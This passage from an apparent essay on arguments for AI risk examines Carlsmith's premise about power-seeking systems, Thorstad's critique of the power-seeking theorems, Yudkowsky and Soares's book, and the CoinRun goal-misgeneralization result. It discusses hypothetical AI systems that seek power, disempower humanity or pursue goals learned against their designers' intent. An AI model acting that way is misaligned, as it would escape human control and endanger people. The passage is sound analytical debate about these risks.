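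Finally, the argument doesn't depend on most systems seeking power. Carlsmith's premise is only about "some" systems, so Thorstad asks for more than it requires when he speaks of "a wide range of intelligent agents". If a thousand systems each had an independent 1% chance of seeking power, at least one almost certainly would. The chances wouldn't really be independent, because many systems would be copies of one model or share training methods. A single bad system also isn't enough for Disempowerment, since people could use the others to help contain it. Still, the word "most" in the theorems matters less if the premise is only about some systems. Power-seeking goals could be dangerous even if they were a small minority of possible goals, and a large majority could be harmless if training almost never produced them.

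### Recent arguments with and without the theorems

Some of the best-known recent warnings make no visible use of the theorems. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training like today's will produce alien minds with preferences very different from ours, and that these minds will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The critique says the book supports this with an analogy to evolution and offers no theory that data could refute.

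The book's website does contain a counting argument, which is that an AI may aim at something other than what its designers trained it for "because there are many ways to perform well in training". This resembles the idea behind Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, without the definitions. One participant in the debate about Belrose and Pope's essay objected by citing the CoinRun result, in which the agent learned to pursue the coin once it was moved in a small share of training levels. Countless strange goals would also have fit those levels, but the agent learned the intended one. The participant concluded that the number of ways to do well in training is a poor guide to what a network learns, but not that alignment is easy.

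Other recent work keeps the idea of instrumental convergence but replaces the theorems' counting argument. Tarsney uses his own definition of power, and *The Veto Variable* starts from the risk that people will intervene. Thorstad, by contrast, gives the theorems more space than Carlsmith does, because he regards them as the leading formal attempt to support a step he thinks the informal arguments fail to establish. Building on Gallow, he concludes that deriving dangerous power-seeking takes more than minimal assumptions about the agent. Any derivation also needs assumptions about how the system is built, what it can learn and which environments it is trained in.
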